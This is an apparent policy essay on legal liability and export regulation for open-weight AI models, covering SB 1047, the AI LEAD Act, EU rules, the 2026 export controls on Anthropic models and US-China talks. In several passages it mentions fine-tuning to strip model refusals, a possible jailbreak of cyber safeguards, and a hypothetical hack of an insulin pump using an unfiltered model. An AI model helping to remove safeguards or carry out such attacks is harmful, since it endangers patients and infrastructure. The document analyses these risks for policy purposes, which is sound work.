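In the US, ordinary state law still governs most liability claims over harm done with a released model. The first major attempt to write special rules for frontier models was the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), known as SB 1047. It would have required developers to take reasonable care that their models didn't cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It would also have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

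SB 1047 required the original developer's tests to cover changes made after training, including the removal of safeguards. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model became a developer only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The fine-tuning run on Llama 3.1 405B described earlier, with 300 million tokens, would have used about one forty-thousandth of that number of operations. An early draft, dated 16 May 2024, had no such threshold. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* explains that this draft let someone alter another company's model indefinitely without taking over the liability.

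The final definition of a covered "derivative" also seems to contain a mistake. Read literally, it included fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which would have excluded nearly all copies cheaply fine-tuned to remove refusals. The legislature almost certainly did not intend this, since it required developers to test for such changes.

Only California's attorney general could have sued under SB 1047, although other claims would have remained available. The penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones, on top of damages. If that compute cost $100 million, the maximum penalties would be $10 million and $30 million. A developer could defend itself by showing that its precautions compared well with those of similar companies. Much like the later FRONTIER Act, the bill excluded harm from public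 information only if people could get the information from a source other than a covered model.

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. The blogger thezvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, replied that the safeguards it required mostly amounted to having a policy, publishing it and following it. That fairly describes much of the bill, but the bill also banned unreasonably risky releases, and a developer couldn't have satisfied that ban with paperwork alone.

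The *AI LEAD Act*, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in the U.S. Senate in September 2025, would give injured people a right to sue in federal court. It would apply to nearly all AI systems, with no compute threshold and no exemption for open-source models. A claimant could win by proving negligent design, an inadequate warning, a broken promise about the product, or a defect that made it unreasonably dangerous. The last ground is strict liability, and it covers foreseeable misuse. The bill also covers financial and reputational harm, which makes it much broader than the EU directive.

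The AI LEAD Act requires proof of a reasonable alternative design for most design claims. "Design" includes the choice of training data, testing and fine-tuning, so a victim could argue that the developer should have filtered dangerous material out of the training data. But the definition doesn't mention the method of release, and a court might therefore refuse to count keeping the weights private as an alternative design, even though that would often be the most effective precaution.

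Under the bill, a developer isn't strictly liable for harm caused solely by a substantial modification, which excludes any change the developer authorised or could reasonably have anticipated. Every open-weight developer can anticipate that someone will remove its model's refusals, so the defence would rarely help with this change, the most common one. The modifier could argue that the licence authorised the change, though a court might still hold that the modifier had "produced" a new system. Congress should state that a person who removes safeguards and distributes the result is responsible for it, even if the original developer anticipated the change.

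Hosts and other businesses that operate a model are "deployers" under the AI LEAD Act. They can be liable in the developer's place if the developer is bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, and can then try to recover the money from the developer. A court must release a deployer from the case if the developer is present and able to pay, unless the deployer substantially modified or intentionally misused the product. These rules would encourage American hosts to check who made a model before offering it, but would give a host with a solvent American supplier little reason to watch for misuse on its own machines. The bill also bans contract terms that unreasonably limit a developer's liability, which would probably make the standard "as is" disclaimer unenforceable for claims the bill covers.

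On 7 October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, according to Targeted News Service. Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026) reports that the act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents cause harm. The draft needs to specify whose agent it is when a stranger runs downloaded weights, because a developer that only published the model can't stop the agent as it could if it operated the agent itself. On the same day, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released a framework for catastrophic AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

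Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that a week earlier, senators from both parties had called for civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models, arguing that it would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents. In September, Stan described the Senate draft that includes a duty of care. That draft would leave victims worse off if it overrode ordinary negligence claims as well as state AI laws and gave victims no new right to sue.

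The civil penalties in the SAFE AI Act outline from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs would punish a company but not compensate its victims. Breaking one of the later draft's safety standards would be good evidence of negligence, which could help victims in court. Since the draft leaves stronger state laws in place, state lawsuits would probably remain the main way for victims to get compensation.

The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a House draft from June, would override for three years state rules on developing frontier models but would leave product liability to the states, according to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft from March would repeal Section 230 after two years, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*. Model-sharing sites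 would then lose their main protection against claims over users' uploads, but victims would still have to prove that the site was at fault. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court held that a platform doesn't aid a terrorist attack merely because terrorists use its ordinary services. A site that stores millions of models could make a similar argument.

### One injury under each set of rules

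Suppose company A publishes the weights of a model that is good at hacking. B, a pseudonymous hobbyist, removes the model's refusals and uploads the modified version. C, a small hosting company, sells access to B's version without any filters. D pays C, uses the model to break into the network of a home-care provider, and changes the settings on a patient's insulin pump. The patient survives but spends a month in hospital.

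| Rules | A (developer) | B (modifier) | C (host) | D (attacker) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Possible, but hard to prove | Plausible, if the patient can find B | Best claim against a business in the chain | Liable |
| EU directive | Liable only if the model was defective | Excluded if non-commercial | Liable only if the service was defective | Liable under national law instead |
| SB 1047, had it become law | Not liable, because the harm is too small | Not liable | Not liable | Liable under other law |
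| AI LEAD Act | Exposed to strict liability | Unclear | May have to stand in for A | Liable for intentional misuse |

D is at fault under any sensible system but may be in prison, abroad or penniless. C is a better target for a negligence claim than A because it chose a version without refusals, received D's prompts and could have closed the account. C's logs would also record D's prompts and which model responded to them. The patient could sue A too, but would have to show that a reasonable developer wouldn't have published the model in that form and that D couldn't have used a similar one.

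Under the EU directive, both A and C would argue that the model did exactly what D asked. The patient's best claim might be against the pump's manufacturer, which has nothing to do with AI. Poor cybersecurity can make a product defective under the directive, so if the pump accepted dangerous settings from an intruder, the manufacturer could owe full compensation despite D's crime. That would help the patient and give device makers a reason to improve their security, but it would put no pressure on the people who supplied the model.

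SB 1047 was not meant to cover a single injury. If D had instead attacked the power grid and caused $600 million in damage, the attorney general could have sued A for failing to take reasonable care. B's fine-tuning would have been far too small to make B a developer under the bill. Under the AI LEAD Act, A couldn't easily blame B, because A could have anticipated that someone would remove the model's refusals. The patient would still have to prove that A's model was defective. CLAIM might give the patient another ground for suing A, if its final text treats an agent built on downloaded weights as A's.

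If D had downloaded B's version and run it at home, C would not be part of the case and would have no logs of D's use. The patient might then never learn that A's model was involved.

### Changing the rules

A safe harbour would protect a developer from some claims if it met certain conditions before release. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act offers one in exchange for disclosure, which VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* describes as "transparency as the price of limited liability". The Act was written mainly for AI tools used by professionals such as doctors. A doctor can read the disclosure and decide whether to trust the tool, but the patient in the example couldn't have protected herself by reading a report about A's model.

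Developers of open-weight models should have to pass a test, not just disclose information, to get protection from liability. A developer could earn a presumption that it took reasonable care by giving an outside tester the exact model files, passing a tampering test and staying below a fixed ceiling on dangerous capability. It would lose the presumption if it hid results or ignored a warning. Complete immunity would go too far, because testers can't find the worst possible modification, and victims would bear the losses from whatever the testers missed. Until a standard sets a pass mark, this safe harbour would depend on guidance from government institutes.

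Legislators could also shift liability to those who modify a model. This makes sense for companies that sell modified versions, but the rule should depend on what the modifier did, not on how much computing it used. Someone who knowingly removes safeguards from a model with dangerous abilities and offers the result to the public should be liable for the added risk. The rule would have little effect on anonymous hobbyists, but it would reach the hosts that profit from their work. The original developer should keep some responsibility, because otherwise developers could release almost any model and blame the first person to fine-tune it.

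Limiting a developer's liability to foreseeable modifications changes little, because the removal of refusals is always foreseeable. A limit based on the cost of the modification is more useful. For example, a developer could be liable for what a modifier could achieve with $100,000 of computing and publicly available data. If the pre-release test used the same budget, the developer would know in advance what it was responsible for. If an attacker spent $5 million and used secret laboratory data, most of the added danger would come from the attacker. The $100,000 limit would need regular review, because the cost of modifying a model falls over time.

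None of these rules compensates anyone if the defendant can't pay, and limited assets also weaken the incentive to be careful. In the earlier example, $3 million of precautions reduced the chance of a $1 billion loss by half a percentage point. A developer with only $50 million can't lose more than that, so the precautions would save it just 0.5% × $50 million = $250,000 on average, and risking bankruptcy would be cheaper.

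Compulsory insurance could restore the incentive. An insurer that had to cover the full $1 billion would expect to save $5 million if the developer took the precautions, and could lower the premium accordingly. American nuclear plants already have to carry private insurance, with a shared industry fund for larger accidents. But insurers have little data on AI disasters, and since January 2026 the standard forms many American insurers use have included optional exclusions for generative AI.

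Open weights are also awkward to insure because the risk lasts longer than a normal policy. The insurer of a hosted model can demand new filters and refuse to renew if the company doesn't add them. After releasing weights, a developer can stop paying premiums while copies remain in use. A regulator could require a single payment at release that covers claims for a fixed period, such as the ten years the EU directive allows for most claims. It should require this only for models near a capability ceiling, since a premium for a catastrophic attack would make no sense for a small translation model.

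A compensation fund would be more reliable for losses that no defendant or insurer can cover. The EU directive already lets member states use such funds, preferably without public money, when victims can't recover from anyone liable. Developers and large hosts could pay into one according to the number and capability of the models they offer. The patient in the example would get help even if nobody identified the model, as long as the fund's rules covered AI-assisted attacks in general.

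### Whether liability would end non-commercial release

Opponents of liability say that universities, charities and volunteers would stop publishing models if one misuse could bankrupt them. These groups earn no money from a release to pay for insurance, and even an unsuccessful lawsuit is expensive to defend. This is a serious objection to the AI LEAD Act. Under the bill, a student who published an add-on file for an image model would be a developer with the same potential strict liability as Google, so it would be sensible for the student to keep the file private.

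The objection that liability would burden volunteers is much less persuasive against the EU directive, which excludes non-commercial open-source software and holds companies responsible for what they build with it. SB 1047 would not have affected most volunteers either, because it covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. There is no good evidence yet of how developers respond to such rules, because SB 1047 never took effect and the new directive applies only to models released from now on.

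A company could abuse the EU's approach, though, by giving its weights to a friendly nonprofit, letting the nonprofit publish them, and selling services around the model. Courts should therefore look at who paid for the training and who profits from the release. A non-commercial exemption also shouldn't cover the few models above a capability ceiling, because a university's weights can help an attacker as much as a company's. Below that ceiling, an exemption like the EU's would cost victims little, since a volunteer could rarely have paid them.

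## Models released from another country

A law can impose tests, waiting periods and fines on developers, but most of the leading open-weight models come from companies in Beijing and Hangzhou. A regulator in Brussels or Washington can't inspect those companies' offices or stop them from uploading a model. It has to work through organisations it can reach, such as chip sellers, hosting companies and the models' users, or through an agreement with the Chinese government.

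| Tool | What it reaches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Chips, and domestic weights that are still private | Weights that are already public |
| Sanctions on a foreign developer | Business dealings with that company | Free downloads of its models |
| Bans on government use | Public bodies and sometimes their contractors | Everyone else |
| Orders against an app | The developer's own service | Copies on other people's machines |
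| Duties on domestic hosts | Most use of very large models | Foreign hosts and private copies |
| Duties on foreign developers | Companies that want to do business in the country | Companies that ignore the law |
| International agreement | The release itself | Countries that don't take part |

### Export controls

Export controls require a company to get a licence before it sends sensitive goods or technology abroad. They can stop American weights from leaving the country and deprive foreign developers of the chips they need for training, but they don't keep Chinese models out of the US, because those are imports.

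American export controls usually don't cover published weights, because they exclude most technology and software that the public can get and pass on without restriction. A licence is of little use once anyone can get the item. When the Biden administration added a control on model weights in January 2025, it covered only closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. *The Open-Weight Paradox* criticises the exclusion of open models for leaving most open-source development outside the system. The rule also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, so each stronger open release would have freed more closed models from control. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule.

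On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to an AI model for the first time, according to Lawfare. It told Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to two hosted models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and cited a possible jailbreak of their cyber safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone.

According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Commerce Department relied on its power to set interim controls on emerging technologies and on a regulation that lets it tell a particular company that it needs a licence. The legal basis is doubtful. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* points out that a hosted model's weights stay on American servers, and users abroad get only access to its capability.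 According to Harvard Law Review, it is unsettled whether a company exports anything when someone abroad sends a prompt and receives a reply.

The department lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to more safeguards. Cody (2026), in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, argues that the restriction was hard to sustain while comparable capabilities were available elsewhere. For open models, that was an exaggeration in June. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 the day after the directive, but AISI found that it was months behind the best closed models at hacking. By December the argument was much stronger, because Kimi K3.1 Pro had matched Mythos 5 on AISI's new cyber ranges.

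Whatever its legal merits, the directive had an effect because Anthropic could switch its models off and change their safeguards. A similar letter about GLM-5.2 would have achieved nothing, even if Z.ai had wanted to comply.

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. For an American model, the obvious chokepoint is just before publication, when one company still holds the weights. Congress could treat publishing an exceptionally dangerous model as an export that needs a licence. This would amount to the power to block releases that several federal bills already propose, and it would raise the same free-speech problem. *Junger v. Daley*, the appeals court decision that protected source code as speech, was about export controls on encryption software.

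A Chinese model is easiest to control through the supply of chips. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, notes that controls on software and data have historically been far less effective than controls on physical goods. In the 1990s, for example, the encryption program PGP spread around the world despite American restrictions. Chips are harder to copy, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that China can't build more powerful models than the US without American chips, because its own production is limited. Chinese companies had been using advanced chips in data centres outside China, which let them avoid importing any. In November the Commerce Department issued a rule on such remote access, according to CNAS, a Washington think tank.

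Chip controls slow down harmless models as much as dangerous ones, though, and have no effect on weights that are already public. Developers can also make up for some of the missing chips through distillation. Anthropic bans accounts that distil its models on an industrial scale, but it often can't identify them until much of the copying is done, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site.

Just Security argues that export controls on open models would be porous and would reduce American influence, and recommends instead choosing how to release each model according to its risk. This is sensible advice for American developers, but it doesn't help with a developer in another country that chooses differently.

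### Bans on government use and on apps

Governments can restrict which AI products their own staff use without passing a law for everyone else. Texas banned DeepSeek's app from state government devices in January 2025, and Australia banned the company's products from federal government devices a few days later. In the US Congress, the No Adversarial AI Act, introduced in June 2025, would stop federal agencies from buying or using AI from companies in China and a few other countries, with some exceptions.

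These bans make most sense as protection for government data. DeepSeek's app sends users' prompts to servers in China, where the authorities could demand them. But an agency that runs DeepSeek's weights on its own machines doesn't have to send anything to China, so a ban on the weights needs a different justification, such as poor resistance to hijacking or a hidden behaviour that ordinary tests miss. Resistance to hijacking can be measured, and GLM-5.2 did fairly well on it, so a minimum score for every model would protect an agency better than a ban based on country of origin.

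A procurement ban also has to define "Chinese model", which is hard when many large American open models are adaptations of Chinese ones. If the ban covers only models from Chinese companies, an American company can fine-tune Qwen and sell the result to the government. If it covers everything derived from a Chinese model, the agency needs reliable records of where each model came from.

European data protection authorities have acted against DeepSeek too. The company told Italy's authority, the Garante, that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. On 30 January 2025 the Garante ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data, and the app disappeared from the Italian app stores. In June 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content because it transferred Germans' data to China without adequate protection. The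 Digital Services Act required the two companies to consider the report but let them decide whether to remove the app.

Neither action affected the weights. An Italian company could still download DeepSeek's models from Hugging Face and run them on a server in Milan, which was arguably better for privacy. But someone who wanted to misuse a model could do the same. Data protection law restricts how people's information is handled, so a regulator can't use it to limit a downloaded model's ability to hack.

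### The EU's rules for foreign developers

The EU AI Act applies to any developer that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. A foreign developer of a systemic-risk model must therefore carry out the same evaluations and file the same incident reports as a European one, and must appoint a representative in the EU even if its model is open source.

These duties are harder to enforce against a company with no office or assets in Europe. A fine of 3% of worldwide turnover deters a company only if the Commission can collect it. The Commission has more influence over a developer that sells API access to European customers or wants large companies to trust its models. None of the leading Chinese developers was among the first signatories of the Code of Practice in August 2025, so the Commission can't assume that they follow its procedures.

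The Commission has announced no fine, restriction or recall of a Chinese open-weight model under the Act, and it hasn't said whether any Chinese developer received its August requests for information. A Chinese developer could respond to stronger enforcement by excluding the EU from its licence. A European company that built the model into a product would then take on the provider's duties, which it might be unable to meet because it didn't train the model. This would discourage ordinary businesses from using the model, but the weights would be just as easy to download.

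Europe also has few alternatives to Chinese models. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* warns that adopting them uncritically would replace one dependency with another. Regulators may hesitate to restrict models that European companies such as Renault and Siemens already use, particularly if the main replacements are closed American services.

A rule for hosts could avoid much of this difficulty. Importers of toys and machinery into the EU already have to check that the foreign manufacturer has done its safety assessment. Similarly, a regulator could forbid commercial hosts from offering any model above a capability threshold unless somebody had tested those exact weights and filed the results. If the developer refused to take part, a host could pay for the test. The computing for 40 attempts on a cyber range would cost around $1,700, assuming failed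 attempts cost about as much as K3.1 Pro's successful attacks, which AISI put at about $42 each. Expert staff and tampering tests would cost far more, but all hosts could rely on one set of results.

Regulators can also set rules for the systems built around a foreign model. Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, told Hall that safety increasingly depends on the whole system, including what an AI agent has permission to do. A hospital can stop an agent from changing patient records without approval, wherever the model was made. This restriction protects the hospital from accidents and hijacking, but it doesn't restrict agents that criminals build themselves.

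### The dispute of July 2026

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Within a day it had overtaken Anthropic's Fable 5 on a widely watched ranking of programming ability, according to The Wire China. Four days after the release, Axios reported that parts of the Trump administration had repeatedly tried to restrict Chinese open models. PPC Land summarises the proposals:

- The Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese AI companies to its Entity List, which restricts business with them.
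- The National Security Agency and the White House's cyber office considered a public warning about Chinese AI companies.
- The White House considered an executive order that would let US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches.
- The Commerce Department circulated draft rules based on its powers over technology supply chains.

Officials who worried about stifling innovation had stopped all of these efforts. But Axios' sources thought the balance had shifted after Kimi's success and the departure of advisers such as Sriram Krishnan. One described a slower approach than an outright ban, using procurement rules, threats of listing and public pressure. Another said that leading AI companies or their allies urged officials every few months to ban open-source models.

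The Entity List would probably have achieved the least. It restricts what people may export to a listed company and doesn't clearly forbid downloading a file that the company has given away. The Commerce Department put Zhipu, now called Z.ai, on the list in January 2025, but Hugging Face still used the company's GLM-5.2 model to investigate a break-in to its own systems. The supply-chain rules could have gone much further, because they let the department prohibit American businesses from using a foreign adversary's technology.

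Making hosts liable was the most promising idea, because hosts can see prompts and close accounts. But no host can guarantee that a model is secure, so a strict version would have been a ban in practice. A duty to take reasonable precautions, applied to models from every country, would be easier to justify.

The industry letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026) came out on 24 July with 77 signatories. Willison (2026) reports in *Open letters about AI development* that it had 235 by 2 August. Willison says Microsoft shepherded the letter, whereas Axios, in *Anthropic's lonely island*, credits Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, with leading it.

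The signatories argue that open weights make AI cheaper, increase competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They admit that developers can't control weights once they are published and that modified versions are hard to trace, but say prohibition is the wrong response because defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. They also argue that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They want the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, pay for shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid "premature restrictions". They defend distillation as a normal technique but accept targeted action against unlawful copying.

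The letter never mentions China, although the proposals that prompted it were about Chinese models. This omission let companies with different interests sign it. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, Microsoft and Amazon rent out servers, and start-ups want cheap models to build on. The signatories' claims about price and competition are well supported, but the letter offers little evidence that openness improves safety.

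Amodei replied three days later on Anthropic's website that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He argued that a ban on business use would not stop criminals and terrorists, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. It also would not address his main worry, that an authoritarian government might build the most powerful models and use them for military superiority or repression. Such a government could train its most dangerous model in secret and never publish it.

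Instead, Amodei asked for tighter chip controls, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, from any country. The tests would cover hacking risks, biological risks, and alignment (whether a model pursues goals its developer didn't intend). He added that testing would have to be global to be effective, so even the Chinese Communist Party would need to agree.

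Amodei is right that a ban on business use would do little about deliberate misuse. He says less about the danger to businesses. If a foreign model had a hidden weakness, a ban would protect the companies that would otherwise rely on it. But no public evidence shows that the leading Chinese models contain deliberate backdoors, so the harm that a general ban would prevent is speculative. The ban itself would certainly do harm. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research" (Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*).

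David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed labs of wanting the government "to eliminate their open-source competition". Closed labs do stand to benefit from greater scrutiny of open models, as Axios notes. Anthropic opposes a ban, but that doesn't disprove the charge, because it would also gain if chip controls and action on distillation held back cheaper Chinese rivals.

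Mandatory tests would apply to Anthropic's own models too, but they could still protect it from competition, depending on the details. A small open developer could take a free government test of its weights, but might not be able to afford a year of private audits. A requirement to monitor users would favour closed labs, because no open-weight developer could meet it. Legislators can judge a proposed test on these points without determining its supporters' motives.

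Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones, but Axios pointed out that the US had no detailed standards for its own models. A government that holds foreign models to unwritten standards is likely to be suspected of protectionism.

### China's own rules

China regulates public AI services more strictly than published weights. Its 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A company that launches an influential chatbot there has to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. The rules exclude research and development that isn't offered to the Chinese public, so a developer can publish weights worldwide without the checks required to launch its own chatbot in China.

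Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, is confident that the Chinese government could stop a release "through legal or other means". He concludes that officials didn't regard DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. He thinks fear of dissidents is unlikely to change their minds, because the state already monitors the platforms a dissident would need to reach many people. He considers a cyber threat to Chinese interests a more plausible reason for a crackdown. Open releases also benefit China by attracting investment and talent to its start-ups, creating customers for its cloud companies and undercutting expensive American services.

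Chinese officials have acknowledged the risks. A safety framework published in September 2025 under the guidance of the country's internet regulator warned that open-source models can pass their defects on to products built on them and make it easier for criminals to train malicious models. In a speech on 17 July 2026, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source, and also for stronger risk awareness and better measures against loss of control. Webster reads the speech as evidence of an unresolved tension between these aims, rather than as an unconditional endorsement of open weights.

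China's AI legislation is at an early stage. A new article in its Cybersecurity Law directs the state to support AI innovation while strengthening risk prevention and security supervision, but contains no detailed duties for companies. The national legislature included AI legislation in its 2025 and 2026 work plans but has not published an official draft of a general AI law, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*.

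China's export controls are developing faster. In July the commerce ministry reportedly discussed limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Trivium China Podcast described Beijing as restricting the spread of its models abroad while Washington restricted their entry into the United States. On 16 October the ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that one stated aim was preventing misuse, including by systems that write and modify malicious software on their own.

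The draft would prohibit exports of the core technology of large models trained on the most sensitive national data, and of agents that serve defence, critical infrastructure or core government work, according to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times. It would restrict exports of other important models, so companies would need a licence to export them.

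The draft would exempt open-source technology only if it is already public through open-source releases or academic papers. New open-source exports would still need a license, though the process would be simplified. The draft therefore seems to give officials a chance to examine a new model before its developer publishes the weights, when a review is most useful.

China's draft covers the transfer of the underlying technology but not access through websites, apps and APIs. American practice has been almost the reverse. The US used export controls to restrict access to a hosted model, while its rules did not restrict published weights. If the aim is to prevent irreversible mistakes, regulating the transfer is the better choice.

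But a licence isn't a safety test, so Chinese officials could approve a model that threatened hospitals in Europe, or block a harmless one to protect a commercial secret. Until the rules are final, exporters have to register certain transfers in advance. According to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster announced on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had registered to release models openly and license them abroad. This interim system was already in force when Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro, which is very good at hacking, and it evidently didn't prevent the release.

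### What the US and China have agreed

President Trump hosted Xi in Washington from 24 September. As the summit opened, Hedlin complained that what to do about open-weight models had received surprisingly little attention. AsiaOne reports that the two governments set up a dialogue and an incident-communications channel for advanced AI that month. They had also agreed to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons. They haven't announced any commitment on open weights, such as a shared test, a notice period or a capability level above which neither country would allow publication.

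A shared testing rule would need agreed test settings and a common definition of a dangerous model, based on capability after tampering. Without agreed settings, a Shanghai laboratory might report that a modified model broke into 4 of 40 simulated networks while a London laboratory reported 12 of 40. The two could argue indefinitely about whether one side had suppressed the result or merely used worse tools.

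Neither government would want to hand over its full set of hacking or biology questions, because the questions could reveal what its experts know. They could share the methods, thresholds and some harmless practice tasks, and let each country's institute test with its own private questions. A Chinese developer will sometimes accept foreign testers, as Moonshot did when it cooperated with CAISI and AISI before publishing Kimi K3's weights.

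Compliance would be easier to check for open-weight models than for secret military ones. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can compare their hash with the one on the test certificate and repeat the tests. Other countries would soon find out if a government had approved a dangerous model, but by then it would be too late to recall the weights.

Each government would also have to be able to stop a release that failed. China almost certainly can, but the US might not be able to, because the American framework is voluntary and none of the federal bills has passed. An agreement between the two would leave out developers elsewhere, such as Mistral in France, but it would still cover most of the leading open models, and the two governments could press other countries to join.

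Biological weapons are the best starting point for cooperation between the United States and China. Amodei thinks that limited cooperation against AI-enabled biological weapons may be possible, because preventing them is in China's interest too. A pandemic would spread beyond the country that was attacked. An agreement on hacking would be much harder to negotiate, since each government spies on the other's networks and might see an advantage in models that help it do so.

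In the meantime, the new incident channel could carry urgent warnings about open models, if the governments agreed to this use. If an American or British tester had found a serious biological danger in K3.1 Pro while it was still a hosted model, officials could have sent the evidence to Beijing and asked for a delay in releasing the weights. Both sides would have to decide beforehand who receives such a warning, what evidence it must contain and how quickly they will answer.
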